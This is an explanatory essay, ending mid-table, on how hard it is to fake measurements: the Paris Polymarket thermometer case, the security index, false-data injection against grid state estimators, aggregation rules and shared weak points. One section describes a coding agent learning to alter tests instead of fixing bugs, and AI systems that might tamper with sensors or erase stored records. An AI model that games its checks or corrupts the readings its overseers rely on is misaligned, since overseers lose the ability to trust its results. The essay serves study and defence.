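# How hard it is to fake a measurement: corruption cost, sensing density and redundancy as limits on grading

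## How a grade rests on a measurement, and how the measurement can be faked

Corruption cost is the least money, effort, access and risk that somebody needs in order to make a grader accept a chosen false result. The concept applies wherever people use instrument readings to pay, rank, punish or train, because a grader rarely observes what it is grading directly. A thermometer reading decides who wins a weather bet. A ship's receiver works out its position from radio signals that a nearby transmitter could imitate. The program that trains an AI system uses a number computed by another program. In each case, someone can get a good grade by doing the work or by faking the reading, and faking it can be much easier. Control engineers, economists and researchers in satellite navigation and machine learning have all studied corruption cost, and they disagree about what determines it.

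### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket is a betting site where people trade contracts on real events, including the daily high temperature in Paris. It reportedly settled the Paris contract using a single sensor belonging to Météo-France, the national weather service. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) places the sensor near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April 2026, its reading rose about 4 °C in twelve minutes and then fell back. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the recorded high for Paris was 22 °C, after an afternoon that had averaged 18 °C, and that a Polymarket user collected $14,000.

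Nine days later it happened again. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the station recorded 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, a slow cooling to 16.9 °C, and then a jump to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes. Humidity fell abruptly at about the same time. One trader had bet that 18 °C would not be the day's high. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) puts the stake at $119 and the profit at $21,398. The trader paid roughly half a cent for each dollar of payout, so the other traders must have thought the outcome was almost certain.

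The readings and payouts are documented, as is the complaint that Météo-France filed with the airport police after its technicians inspected the station. The agency told DL News (2026) that it was acting on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data, but it has not publicly described those findings. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm, found no matching spike at other weather stations in the area. Tampering remains a suspicion. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who used to work at Météo-France, thinks somebody probably held a heating device near the sensor, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). Most retellings mention a hairdryer and a cigarette lighter, but those details come from online forums.

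The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. In July the French gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. Its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) said only that the sensors "may have been hacked", and a month later Boursorama's *Polymarket conteste son interdiction en France* still called the manipulation alleged. No arrest or charge appears to have followed by early December 2026. Polymarket let the payouts stand and on 19 April moved its Paris contract to a station at Le Bourget airport. Critics cited by Ta Nea thought this changed nothing, because the contract still depends on one data provider.

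The ground truth is the state of the world that the grader cares about, here how warm Paris actually got on 15 April. A measurement is any reading, record or label used as evidence of the ground truth, here 21.9 °C. The grade is the conclusion somebody draws from the measurement, here "the high was not 18 °C", and money was then transferred on the basis of it. Corruption is any deliberate act that makes a measurement differ from the ground truth, whether at the instrument, around it, or later in the data path.

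Pilots and air traffic controllers need to know the state of the air over the tarmac. They use the same station's data for take-offs and for choosing runways, as Hallali pointed out to The Straits Times. The contract paid on the highest temperature the station recorded, and the station did record 21.9 °C. Most of the people who lost money would presumably reject a literal reading of those terms, which would make the measurement itself the ground truth and leave nothing to corrupt.

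If this was corruption, the risk of punishment was probably most of the corruption cost. The $119 was the stake, so it doesn't count. A cordless hairdryer is cheap, and access seems to have meant getting close to an instrument by the airport perimeter. French law provides for up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000 for interfering with an automated data system. A culprit would have discounted those penalties by the chance of getting caught, and may have thought that chance was small.

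The words "least" and "chosen" in the definition both do some work here. Because the cost is that of the cheapest route, a successful attack only ever gives an upper bound on it; somebody cleverer might have done the same for less. And the cost depends on which false result the attacker wants. Twelve minutes of warm air are enough to raise a daily maximum. To lower it, somebody would have had to keep the sensor cool through the whole warm part of the afternoon, in daylight, at a working airport. The thermometer is the same in both cases and so is the size of the lie, yet the second is far more expensive. (Whether either is worth the trouble depends on the prize as well, which is a separate matter.)

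### The measuring chain

A reading passes through several hands, human and mechanical, on its way to a grade, and somebody can corrupt it at any of them.

The chain starts with the air around the instrument. If an attacker warms that air, the sensor still correctly reports the temperature of the few litres around it, and the mistake is to treat those litres as representative of the weather. A camera pointed at a photograph and an inspector shown only a factory's one clean machine are misled in the same way. In the Paris case, the humidity is a clue that someone warmed the air. Air at 21.9 °C can hold over a third more water vapour than air at 16.9 °C, so warming air from the lower temperature to the higher one without adding water reduces its relative humidity by about a quarter. A heater would do this automatically, whereas someone who typed a false temperature into the data would have had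 to remember to falsify the humidity too. It is only a clue, since a careful intruder could have altered both figures, and according to Mealha the investigators were considering digital as well as physical interference.

Someone can also corrupt the sensor itself, changing how it responds by shifting its calibration, blocking its ventilation, or swapping it for another. The effect lasts longer than that of a puff of warm air, and the tampering tends to leave evidence that a technician can find.

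An intruder can alter, replay or block messages on their way from the sensor to the archive. Blocking them can be enough, because graders often take the absence of messages as a sign that all is well. In October 2026 intruders took remote control of the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets and disabled the alerts that temperature probes were supposed to send when cabinets overheated, according to KultureGeek's *Piratage des frigos en supermarchés*. Some cabinets reached 50 °C. A manager who relied on the alerts would have noticed nothing wrong, because there was no false reading to question.

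The stored record, unlike the earlier targets, can be attacked after the event. Anyone with permission to write to the archive can change it once the weather has passed and nobody can measure it again. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit working on the theory of AI alignment, has worried about this link in particular. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* argues that if a reading is just the final entry in a datacenter's files, whoever seizes control of those files can erase whatever the sensors caught, however good the sensors were.

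After the readings are stored, somebody has to combine them into one result, and the rule for doing so (the aggregation rule) has a large effect on how much an attacker must falsify. Polymarket's contract used the maximum, so a single high reading could set the result even if every other reading that day contradicted it. The same twelve minutes would have shifted a 24-hour mean by a few hundredths of a degree. Polymarket also offered a contract on the price of Bitcoin over five minutes, and traders could briefly move the real price by buying or selling Bitcoin just as the contract settled. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found a spike in trading at settlement time and large price reversals right after it. The manipulation disappeared once Polymarket began to settle on a 60-second average, although the price feed itself was no more secure than before.

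The last link is the person or program that reads the result. A program that copies a figure from an official web page can't tell on its own that the figure is wrong, which is roughly Mealha's complaint about Polymarket. A person might notice the error, but can also be pressured. An Israeli journalist has said that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. He was in effect the measuring instrument, so tamper-proof hardware would not have protected the measurement.

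A gauge is a single instrument whose reading alone settles the grade. An attacker needs to corrupt only one link between the instrument and the grade, so the corruption cost is the cost of corrupting the cheapest link. Encrypting the Paris sensor's transmission would have been sensible, but it would not have stopped someone from heating the sensor with a hairdryer.

### Error, and the wrong quantity

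Instruments also give false readings by accident. Sunlight heats a badly placed thermometer, a calibration drifts, or a clerk types 29 for 19. The resulting figure may be as false as a forged one, but accidental errors occur whether or not anyone has bet on the result. They fall on both sides of the truth, or at least on a side nobody chose, and they largely cancel in an average when they are unrelated to one another. Corruption occurs where someone can gain from a false value, and it pushes readings in the direction that benefits that person. A grader who has measured how often sensors fail by accident therefore knows very little about how often they will give false readings when someone can profit from them.

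For the same reason, an odd reading is not enough to show tampering. The meteorologists said that ordinary weather can hardly explain the Paris spikes, but that doesn't rule out a fault. The most important evidence against a fault is whatever the technicians found. The other evidence is that there were two spikes, both in the evening, and both brought large winnings on long-odds bets. Betting volume on both days was more than double the usual for Paris temperature contracts that month, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a strange jump in temperature would draw in traders whatever had caused it.

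A grade can also fail because it rests on an accurate measurement of the wrong quantity. Charles de Gaulle airport lies well outside Paris, and on many days an accurate thermometer there will disagree with an accurate one in the city centre, even though nobody has tampered with either. In the same way, an accurate test score can misrepresent a student's education, and an accurate count of closed tickets can misrepresent how satisfied customers are. Faking and measuring the wrong quantity need different remedies. Fifty more thermometers around the runway would make the airport's temperature much harder to fake, but they wouldn't reduce the grader's error about the temperature in the city.

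The line between the two is not always clear. The Bitcoin traders really did move the price, and the feed reported it accurately. It still seems best to call this corruption, because they moved the price to make the reading misleading, and the price returned to normal when they stopped, much as the air at the airport did.

### A learner that sees only the readings

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system tries an action, a program returns a number called the reward, and an update makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug, and its reward is 1 if a test for the bug passes and 0 otherwise. The agent can make the test pass by repairing the program or by altering the test. If attempts at repair succeed three times in ten and attempts to alter the test succeed nine times in ten, the expected rewards are 0.3 and 0.9, so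 training shifts the agent towards altering the test. A real success and a faked one produce the same update because the reward depends on whether the test passes, not on whether the bug is gone. Training therefore favours the method that makes the test pass more reliably and with less effort.

An AI system can corrupt a measurement without intending to. The definition of corruption includes the word "deliberate", but it is far from clear that a half-trained network deliberates, so for an AI system it is enough that selection for high readings favours the act. The first time a robot accidentally bumps its camera and gets a high score, that is honest error. If training then reinforces the bump until the robot does it every time, the robot is corrupting the measurement.

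A learner of this simple kind can only reinforce what it happens to try. If only a long and precise sequence of steps will fool the sensors, random trial will probably never find it. ARC grants that making sensors robust against randomly generated actions is much easier than making them robust against a powerful AI. ARC is concerned with systems that plan, using a model to predict what the sensors will show after each possible action and picking an action whose predicted readings look good. If tampering is easier than the task, this search can arrive at tampering on the first attempt, with no earlier tampering to reinforce. ARC also warns that people who harden their sensors bit by bit may get a system that works well for a long time and then fails abruptly and catastrophically.

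The usual formal statement of the problem is older. In 2017 Tom Everitt and four co-authors published *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which describes a world made up of states $s$. Each state has a true reward $\dot R(s)$. The agent never sees it. What it observes is

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. The agent's regret is the true reward it misses by not following the best policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. Everitt and his co-authors proved that if nothing at all restricts the true rewards or the corruption, no policy can guarantee a regret lower than half the largest possible.

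Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent in a world with true reward $\dot R$ could make the same observations in a mirror world with true reward $1 - \dot R$ and a different corruption function. It can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same in both, and any behaviour that raises its true reward in one lowers it by the same amount in the other. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to the gap between the best policy and the worst, so in at least one world its regret is at least half that gap. Watching the same channel for longer doesn't help, because the two worlds keep producing identical readings.

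Their notion of corruption was wider than the one used here. It included accidents, badly chosen rewards and anything else that separates the observed reward from the true one. The paper's proposed solution may be its more useful part. If the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states, and only a limited number of states are corrupt, it can compare the reports and recover the true reward.

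That is the step from a single gauge to a measuring network, in which somebody continuously compares and updates readings from many instruments. Four properties of such a network might change the corruption cost: the number of measurements that bear on the same quantity, their density (for example, sensors per square kilometre or per unknown quantity), their independence of one another, and their persistence, meaning how long and how continuously the measuring goes on. One view, common in control theory, is that every further independent sensor raises the corruption cost, because a false picture has to be consistent with all of them. A more pessimistic view is that the corruption cost depends on the easiest shared weak point to exploit, meaning a single component, supplier, channel or store through which an attacker can corrupt many measurements at once. An economist is more likely to say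 that the absolute corruption cost hardly matters, as long as it exceeds what the faker gains. Some alignment theorists hold that a strong enough optimiser, a system that searches for whatever actions score well by the grader's measurements, will find a way to fool any set of sensors that people can build.

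## The view that more independent sensors raise the price of faking

Control engineers who study sensor attacks mostly work on machines, pipe networks and electricity grids, where known equations connect the sensor readings. If an attacker falsifies one reading, it contradicts others, and the attacker has to falsify some of those too to hide the contradiction. Engineers can calculate how many readings the attacker has to falsify, and they can raise that number by adding sensors in the right places. If each sensor takes separate effort to corrupt, the corruption cost rises too.

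### When a false picture passes every check

Let $x$ be the true state of the system, a list of $n$ unknown quantities such as the flows through several pipes, and let $z$ be the list of $m$ readings. In the simplest model,

$$z = Hx + a.$$

The matrix $H$ has one row per sensor and gives the reading that each untouched sensor would show in any state. The attack $a$ lists how much the attacker has shifted each reading, with a zero for every untouched sensor. Engineers normally assume that the attacker knows $H$ and that untouched readings would determine the state uniquely.

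The grader can't see $x$ or $a$, but can check whether any state at all would produce the readings that arrived. Suppose the attacker picks a false change of state $c$ and sets $a = Hc$. Then

$$z = Hx + Hc = H(x + c),$$

which is exactly what untouched sensors would show if the true state were $x + c$. No test that uses only $z$ and $H$ can tell the two situations apart. The reverse holds too. If the readings pass, some state $x'$ satisfies $z = Hx'$, so $a = H(x' - x)$, and the attack had the form $Hc$ after all. An attack therefore passes every consistency check exactly when $a = Hc$ for some $c$, and it misleads the grader whenever $c$ is not zero.

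Tang, Kuijper and colleagues (2018), in *Linear system security*, proved the equivalent for linear systems that change over time, using whole histories of readings instead of single ones. Their detector puts the readings into the system's equations and raises an alarm if the equations don't balance. An attack goes undetected exactly when the attacker's additions, taken on their own, form a history that the system could have produced. For example, if an oven loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute, an attacker who adds a steady 5 °C to its thermometer readings will set off the alarm, but one who starts with 5 °C and shrinks the addition by a tenth every minute will not be detected.

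### The security index

The security index $d$ is the smallest number of sensors that an undetectable attack can touch:

$$d = \min_{c \neq 0} \lVert Hc \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries in a list. Chong and Kuijper (2016), in *Vulnerability of linear systems against sensor attacks*, took the name from earlier research on power grids and the idea from error-correcting codes. Whoever designs such a code spaces out the valid messages so that any two of them differ in at least $d$ symbols, and a few garbled symbols can't turn one into another. In a physical system the equations fix most of the spacing, and an engineer can change it only by choosing what to measure.

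Two theorems follow. If an attacker alters fewer than $d$ sensors, $a$ has too few non-zero entries to equal $Hc$ for any non-zero $c$, so the readings are inconsistent and the grader can detect the attack. If the attacker alters fewer than $d/2$ sensors, the grader can also recover the true state. Suppose two states $x$ and $x'$, with attacks $a$ and $a'$ that each alter fewer than $d/2$ sensors, produce the same readings. Then $a - a' = H(x' - x)$ has fewer than $d$ non-zero entries, which is impossible unless $x$ and $x'$ are the same state. So only one state fits the readings with fewer than $d/2$ corrupt sensors, and the grader can accept it.

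Tang and colleagues describe a system with seven sensors and an index of 5. If an attacker corrupts one or two sensors, the grader can detect and correct the false readings. If three or four are corrupt, the grader will still know that something is wrong but may be unable to work out the true readings. An attacker who corrupts five can go undetected if they are the right five and their false values are consistent with each other.

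So blocking a grade can require corrupting fewer sensors than faking one. Someone who would be satisfied if the grader reached no verdict, such as a contractor who expects to fail an inspection, needs to corrupt three of the seven sensors, while someone who wants a specific false result accepted without question needs at least five.

*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) connects the index to a property that engineers already test for. A system is observable if its state can be reconstructed from its readings. If it would remain observable after losing any $2q$ sensors, its index is at least $2q + 1$, because a false change that showed up on only $2q$ sensors would be undetectable without them. If $2q$ is the most it can lose, the index is exactly $2q + 1$. The grader can then detect attacks on up to $2q$ sensors and correct attacks on up to $q$. An engineer who has planned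 for breakdowns therefore already knows something about a plant's resistance to fraud, since the plant can correct for one corrupt sensor for every two it could do without.

The index can't exceed the number of sensors, and Chong and Kuijper showed that it reaches that number only if each sensor's history alone is enough to reconstruct the whole state. They add that linear systems meet this condition for almost any choice of coefficients. But in a network spread over a large area, each sensor typically measures its own neighbourhood, many of the coefficients are zero, and the index can be far below the number of sensors.

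### A worked example

Two pipes carry water into a tank at 30 and 20 litres a minute, and one pipe carries all of it out at 50. Each pipe has a meter. An attacker who changes the first reading to 40 leaves the grader with 40, 20 and 50, which don't add up. The grader can't tell which meter is wrong, since the true flows might be 30 and 20, or 40 and 10, or 40 and 20 with a faulty reading on the outflow. If the attacker also changes the outflow reading to 60, the readings add up again. The false change of state is $c = (10, 0)$ and the attack is $a = (10, 0, 10)$. No attack on a single meter passes, so the index is 2.

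Now the owner fits a fourth meter, this one on the outflow. The attacker can still report inflows of 40 and 10, because they total 50 and agree with both outflow meters. The index stays at 2, and it would stay there even with a hundred meters on the outflow. If the owner instead fits a second meter to each inflow, the index rises to 3. A lie about one inflow alone then has to involve both of its meters and the outflow meter, and a lie about both inflows involves at least four meters. The grader can also correct a single false reading. If the meters read 40 and 30 on the first pipe, 20 and 20 on the second and 50 on the outflow, and only one meter is corrupt, it must be the one reading 40.

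| Meters on | Number of meters | Fewest to corrupt for any false picture (the index) | Fewest to corrupt for a false total |
|---|---|---|---|
| each inflow, the outflow | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| each inflow, the outflow twice | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| each inflow twice, the outflow | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| each inflow, the outflow, the difference between the inflows | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Four meters can do as well as five if the extra one reads something new, as the last row shows. For a single set of readings, the index cannot exceed $m - n + 1$, because an attacker can always find a false change that leaves $n - 1$ chosen meters unchanged. The highest index that four meters on two unknowns can reach is therefore 3.

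The right-hand column matters to a grader who pays for the total water delivered. For that grader, the second outflow meter was worth buying even though the index didn't change, because the easy lie that remains (40 and 10) leaves the total correct. The index measures how hard it is to tell the easiest lie of any kind, and a grader may not care about that lie.

The system's dynamics can raise the index too. Lee and colleagues simulated three rotating masses joined in a row by springy shafts, with sensors measuring the angle of each mass and the twist between neighbours. In a single snapshot, an attacker could falsify the first angle by altering two sensors, the one on that mass and the one on the adjoining shaft. Over time this fails, because a real twist in the shaft would turn the middle mass, and the sensor there would show no such movement. The index is 3, and one attack that achieves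 it shifts all three angles by the same amount, which leaves both twist readings correct. In the simulation, an attacker began feeding false data into one sensor after two seconds, and the estimate kept following the true motion.

### Electricity grids

A grid's control centre runs a program called a state estimator, which takes in meter readings from across the network and finds the state that fits them best. The program then computes the residual, the gap between the actual readings and those that the fitted state predicts, and it raises an alarm if the residual is too large. Power engineers developed these alarms to deal with bad readings in general, including several bad readings at once. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, pointed out that an attacker who adds $Hc$ can get past them. The estimate $\hat{x}$ simply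 moves by $c$, and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

the same as before, ordinary measurement error included. They call this false-data injection. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to compromise only ten meters in most cases to plant a chosen false value in one state variable.

Liu and colleagues note that an attacker would need more than access to ten of the 1,122 meters. The attacker would also have to know how the grid is currently connected, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages and which normally only the control centre knows. Many of the meters are in substations with guards or fences, and experienced operators might notice that something looks odd. The simulations also used a simplified linear model of power flow, whereas real grids are nonlinear, so it was unclear whether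 the attack would work against real software.

Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested whether meter readings could be falsified undetected in the kind of software that control centres use, loaded with a virtual grid of 14 substations. They gave each meter an index, which is the smallest number of readings an attacker must falsify to shift that meter's reading unnoticed. About a third of the meters had an index of only 3 or 4, and another third had one between 6 and 10. The rest were above 20 or infinite. An index can be infinite because the software treats some facts as certain, such as that no power enters the grid at a point with no generator, and an attacker can't edit those.

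Their target was the flow along one line between two substations, which had an index of 7. The seven readings came from five substations, all in one part of the grid. The true flow was about −15 megawatts (MW). The team shifted it in steps of 50 MW, adjusting the other six readings to match, and the software accepted shifts of up to 150 MW without a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW the estimator stopped converging. The largest accepted shift was more than half the line's nominal flow of 260 MW. When they falsified the target reading alone, the software accepted a shift of 20 MW but flagged and discarded the reading when the shift exceeded 30 MW.

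Corrupting six more readings therefore let the attacker tell a lie more than seven times as large. This supports the engineers' view, since the consistency check forced the attacker to corrupt seven readings instead of one. It also undermines one of the reassurances in Liu and colleagues' paper. Teixeira and colleagues computed the attack from a crude linear model that ignored the grid's current operating state, and it still worked, which suggests that out-of-date knowledge of $H$ hinders an attacker less than one would hope. However, they changed the readings directly in the software's database, so they tested only the consistency check, not how hard it would be to get into five substations.

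They also recalculated the indices as if the operator were taking every possible measurement. The indices went up, but every meter that could be attacked with enough false readings still could be. Instead of adding meters, the operator can secure some of them. If $n$ well-chosen meters are tamper-proof and can determine the $n$ unknowns by themselves, then no non-zero $c$ leaves all of their readings unchanged, so no false picture can pass. In the water example, securing the two inflow meters would be enough.

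The number of readings is a fair guide to the corruption cost only when each reading takes separate effort to corrupt. In a real grid, one terminal usually collects all the readings in a substation, so Teixeira and colleagues argue that an attacker would need five break-ins to corrupt the seven readings, and fewer if the terminals shared a weak point. If sensor $i$ has corruption cost $w_i$ and these costs add up, the corruption cost of a lie is the smallest sum of $w_i$ over any set of sensors that supports it. If every sensor has the same cost $w$, the smallest corruption cost of an undetectable lie is $wd$.

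### Density near the thing that somebody wants to fake

The difficulty of faking a measurement depends on how many sensors would register a change at the spot in question, and hardly at all on the total number of sensors. If one unknown quantity affects only $k$ of the readings, an attacker can change that quantity alone by altering those $k$ sensors, so the index is at most $k$, whether the network has twenty sensors or twenty thousand. That is why altering ten meters out of 1,122 was usually enough.

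Suppose, using invented figures, that a country of 500,000 square kilometres has 5,000 weather stations, or one per 100 square kilometres, and that temperature varies smoothly enough for each station to be informative about anywhere within 10 km. A circle of that radius covers about 314 square kilometres, so an average spot has about three stations that would contradict a false reading there. With ten times the density, it would have about 31. In the sparser network, someone who wants to fake the temperature at one airport has to corrupt only about three of the 5,000 stations, and another 5,000 in a neighbouring country would not raise that number.

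The 10 km figure depends on the size of the false jump and on the weather. On a calm evening, a reading from a station 10 km away is good evidence against a false jump of 4 °C but nearly worthless against one of 0.3 °C, so fewer stations are useful when the jump is smaller. Fewer are also useful in thundery weather, when neighbouring places really do differ. The stations help only if the grader consults them, which did not happen under the Paris contract.

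In networks where sensors and controllers pass information to one another, the layout of the connections matters as well as sensor density. In *A Graph Theoretic Characterization of Perfect Attackability and Detection*, Weerakkody, Liu and colleagues (2015) asked when a central detector is bound to see some effect from an attacker who can take over any $p$ nodes. Their condition is that removing fewer than $p$ other nodes never cuts a node off from the detector. If every route from some node to the detector passes through a set of fewer than $p$ nodes, the attacker can take over both the node and the set, do anything at the node, and cancel every trace before it reaches the detector. Adding twenty sensors behind a single relay therefore gives very little extra protection.

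Weerakkody and colleagues find that the cheapest layout that meets the condition has one sensor for every state variable when sensing is cheap, but only $p$ sensors when sensing is expensive compared with communication, with the money going to links instead. Either design rules out perfectly hidden attacks for almost all values of the system's coefficients.

### The rule that combines the readings

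A grader often has no equations to check readings against, only a set of sensors that should be measuring roughly the same thing and a rule for combining their readings. Wagner (2004), in *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks*, studied how much a few corrupt sensors can change the combined result. In his opening example, a building turns on the air conditioning when the average of all the room temperatures passes a threshold. An occupant who likes the cold holds a cigarette lighter under one thermometer, raising its reading by hundreds of degrees, which is enough to push the average past the threshold and turn on the air conditioning.

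An attacker who controls one of $n$ sensors must shift its reading by $n\delta$ to shift the mean by $\delta$. If a large number is as easy to send as a small one, adding sensors makes the required change larger but no harder to make, so one bad reading can still move the mean by any amount. Wagner stresses that no protocol or encryption can fix this, because the problem is the use of the mean.

A median is much harder to shift than a mean. Suppose nine thermometers read 17.6, 17.7 and so on up to 18.4 °C, so the mean and median are both 18.0. An attacker who changes one reading from 18.0 to 40 raises the mean by about 2.4 degrees and the median by 0.1. If the attacker instead replaces the four coolest readings with 40, the median rises to 18.4, the highest of the genuine readings. A fifth false reading takes it to 40. A median stays within the range of the genuine readings as long as fewer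 than half of the sensors are corrupt. This limit arises for the same reason as the $d/2$ in the correction theorem. When $n$ sensors all measure one quantity directly, any false value has to involve all of them, so the index is $n$ and the grader can correct attacks on fewer than $n/2$. Tang and colleagues use a majority vote in the same way for systems in which every sensor's history could reveal the whole state.

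The maximum, by contrast, becomes easier to raise as sensors are added, because an attacker needs to corrupt only one and will choose the easiest to reach. Suppose that each sensor has a 5% chance of being badly guarded, independently of the others. With one sensor, the attacker has a 5% chance of finding a way in. With 20 sensors the chance is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%. Extra sensors do make the maximum harder to lower, because the attacker has to suppress every sensor that reads above the target value. For the minimum, the effects are reversed, so extra sensors make it easier to lower and harder to raise.

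Counts are harder to distort. If each sensor reports only 0 or 1, and the program rejects anything else, then $k$ corrupt sensors can change the total by at most $k$. Wagner looked at TinyDB, a database system for sensor networks, which offered users the minimum, maximum, average, sum and count. Only the count was resistant to malicious readings.

| Rule, with $n$ sensors | Sensors needed to raise the result as far as the attacker likes | Effect of adding sensors |
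|---|---|---|
| mean | 1 | the false reading must be larger |
| median | about $n/2$ | more sensors to corrupt |
| maximum | 1 | more sensors to choose from |

A mean is harder to corrupt when the grader first throws out implausible values. If a program discards any reading more than 5 degrees from the median, a single corrupt sensor among twenty can move the mean of the rest by about half a degree at most. Wagner recommends this sort of trimming and hopes for "safety in numbers". His analysis assumes that only a few sensors are corrupt, that their channels to the base station are separate, and that nobody has tampered with the base station, which combines the readings. *Adversarially-Robust Gossip Algorithms for Approximate Quantile and Mean Computations*, by Haeupler, Kaufmann and colleagues, presents procedures that need no base station and tolerate adversarial corruption. The machines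 in a network compute approximate medians, other quantiles and means by exchanging messages.

### Room for small lies

The theorems about detection and correction assume perfect sensors. Real sensors have errors, so the grader has to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker can falsify a reading by an amount within that tolerance. If each of the three water meters can be off by up to 1 litre a minute in either direction, the total of the inflow readings can differ from the outflow reading by up to 3 litres a minute without anyone cheating. On a day when the errors happen to be zero, an attacker can add 3 litres a minute to one meter's reading, leave the other two alone, and pass. The index of 2 gives no protection against a false reading of that size.

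Lee and colleagues proved that if every sensor's error stays below a known bound and the attacker corrupts no more sensors than the system can detect, then either the alarm goes off or every false addition is smaller than a fixed multiple of that bound. The multiple depends on the number of sensors and on how well the remaining ones determine the state. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to a class of nonlinear systems, where the alarm similarly misses only attacks too small to distinguish from noise and disturbance. More accurate sensors therefore reduce how much an attacker can falsify readings undetected, even when the number of sensors stays the same.

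Grid software usually treats error as random and sets the alarm threshold by the rate of false alarms operators will accept. A lower threshold catches smaller falsifications but produces more false alarms. Liu and colleagues describe a generalised attack that exploits this tolerance by adding a further distortion to $Hc$, just small enough to keep the residual under the threshold. They found that an attacker who can't reach enough meters for a perfect attack can still introduce some error this way. The 20 MW error that Teixeira and colleagues got past the software with one false reading also stayed within this tolerance, although it shifted the estimate less than the coordinated attack did.

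Whether a small lie is worth telling depends on how the grade responds to the reading. Falsifying a flow reading by three litres a minute is probably not worth the trouble if the customer pays by the litre. But if a contract pays by the whole degree, as the Paris one did, a lie of a few tenths of a degree can be worth as much as a lie of four degrees when the true temperature is close to a boundary. Sharp thresholds make small lies valuable, and a sensor network can remove that value only if its error is smaller than the lies.

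### Finding the cheapest lie

An attacker also has to work out which sensors to corrupt. In *Optimal Sensor Deception to Deviate from an Allowed Itinerary*, Rahmani, Ahadi and Fu (2024) studied this problem for a building whose sensors record people's movements. A visitor is allowed to take certain routes but wants to take a forbidden one. Before setting out, the visitor can alter sensors so that one event is recorded as another. Some alterations are impossible, and each of the others has a cost. The task is to find the set of alterations with the lowest total cost that makes every forbidden route in the plan produce a record that some permitted route could have produced.

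They illustrate it with the Green Vault, the German museum that lost jewels worth $123 million in a 2019 heist. On their floor plan, every room has an occupancy sensor. In their hypothetical attack, swapping three pairs of sensors makes a forbidden tour look like a permitted one, because each swapped sensor still works but reports on the wrong room.

Rahmani and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also yield fast methods for a huge class of other difficult problems. Nobody has such a method, and known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the building gets larger. If the network is large enough, an attacker may never find the deception that takes the least effort.

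NP-hardness protects a grader less than it appears to, because it concerns the worst cases, and particular cases can be easy. For a grid of rooms with 14 sensors and 28 possible events, Rahmani and colleagues' program took about 40 seconds on an ordinary computer to find a deception that altered nine of the events. When they lengthened the routes, the cheapest deception altered 17 events, and the program took a few seconds more. An attacker also doesn't need the cheapest set of alterations, only one that costs less than the prize, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that is to find.

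A defender who wants to know a large network's corruption cost before an attacker does faces the same difficult search for the deception that minimizes this value, and may have to settle for an estimate. Correcting an attack is also hard, because the grader has to find the smallest set of sensors whose corruption would explain the readings. Lee and colleagues shorten this search by testing only a limited number of candidate sets, which is practical when few sensors are corrupt. But the number of candidates rises steeply as the grader prepares for larger attacks. With 20 sensors, there are 190 ways to choose two suspects and 15,504 ways to choose five.

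In some of the buildings that Rahmani and colleagues tried, deception was impossible. This guarantee is stronger than computational difficulty, since a faster computer or a cleverer attacker would not change it. In one such case, every permitted route ended with two sensors firing at the same moment, while the forbidden route ended with only one, and relabelling events cannot turn one event into two. But the guarantee depends on what the attacker can do. Rahmani and colleagues allowed the attacker to swap one event for another but not to jam a sensor so that it recorded nothing, and they leave jamming to future work.

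## The view that the cheapest shared weak point sets the price

The security index is a guide to the corruption cost only if an attacker has to compromise each sensor separately, and security researchers doubt that attackers often have to. Sensors in one network tend to come from the same factory, send their readings over the same cable and fill the same database, so an attacker who gets into any of these can falsify many readings with one break-in. If the researchers are right, a grader who counts sensors will usually overestimate how safe the grade is.

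### The ceiling

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, gave a general method for calculating the cost of an attack. An analyst draws a tree with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. The goal costs as much as the cheapest way of reaching it, and a way that requires several steps costs the sum of those steps. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can use threats instead.

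The same reasoning applies to a sensor network. If a lie needs $k$ false readings, each sensor costs $c$ to corrupt, and one shared component that costs $S$ would let the attacker falsify all of them, then

$$\text{corruption cost} = \min(kc,\ S).$$

Suppose each sensor costs €2,000 to corrupt, and an employee of the company that supplies them all would falsify their readings for €30,000. Faking 5 readings costs €10,000 and faking 15 costs €30,000. Faking 5,000 also costs €30,000, because the attacker bribes the employee instead of corrupting each sensor.

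The grader can raise this ceiling by splitting the sensors among independent suppliers. Take $n = 100$ sensors whose readings the grader combines with a median, so that the attacker needs $k = 51$ of them. If $g$ suppliers provide equal shares, the attacker can corrupt $j$ suppliers and deal with any remaining sensors one by one, at a cost of

$$jS + \max\left(0,\ k - \frac{jn}{g}\right)c,$$

and will choose whichever $j$ makes this smallest.

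| Suppliers | Cheapest way to falsify 51 of 100 readings | Corruption cost |
|---|---|---|
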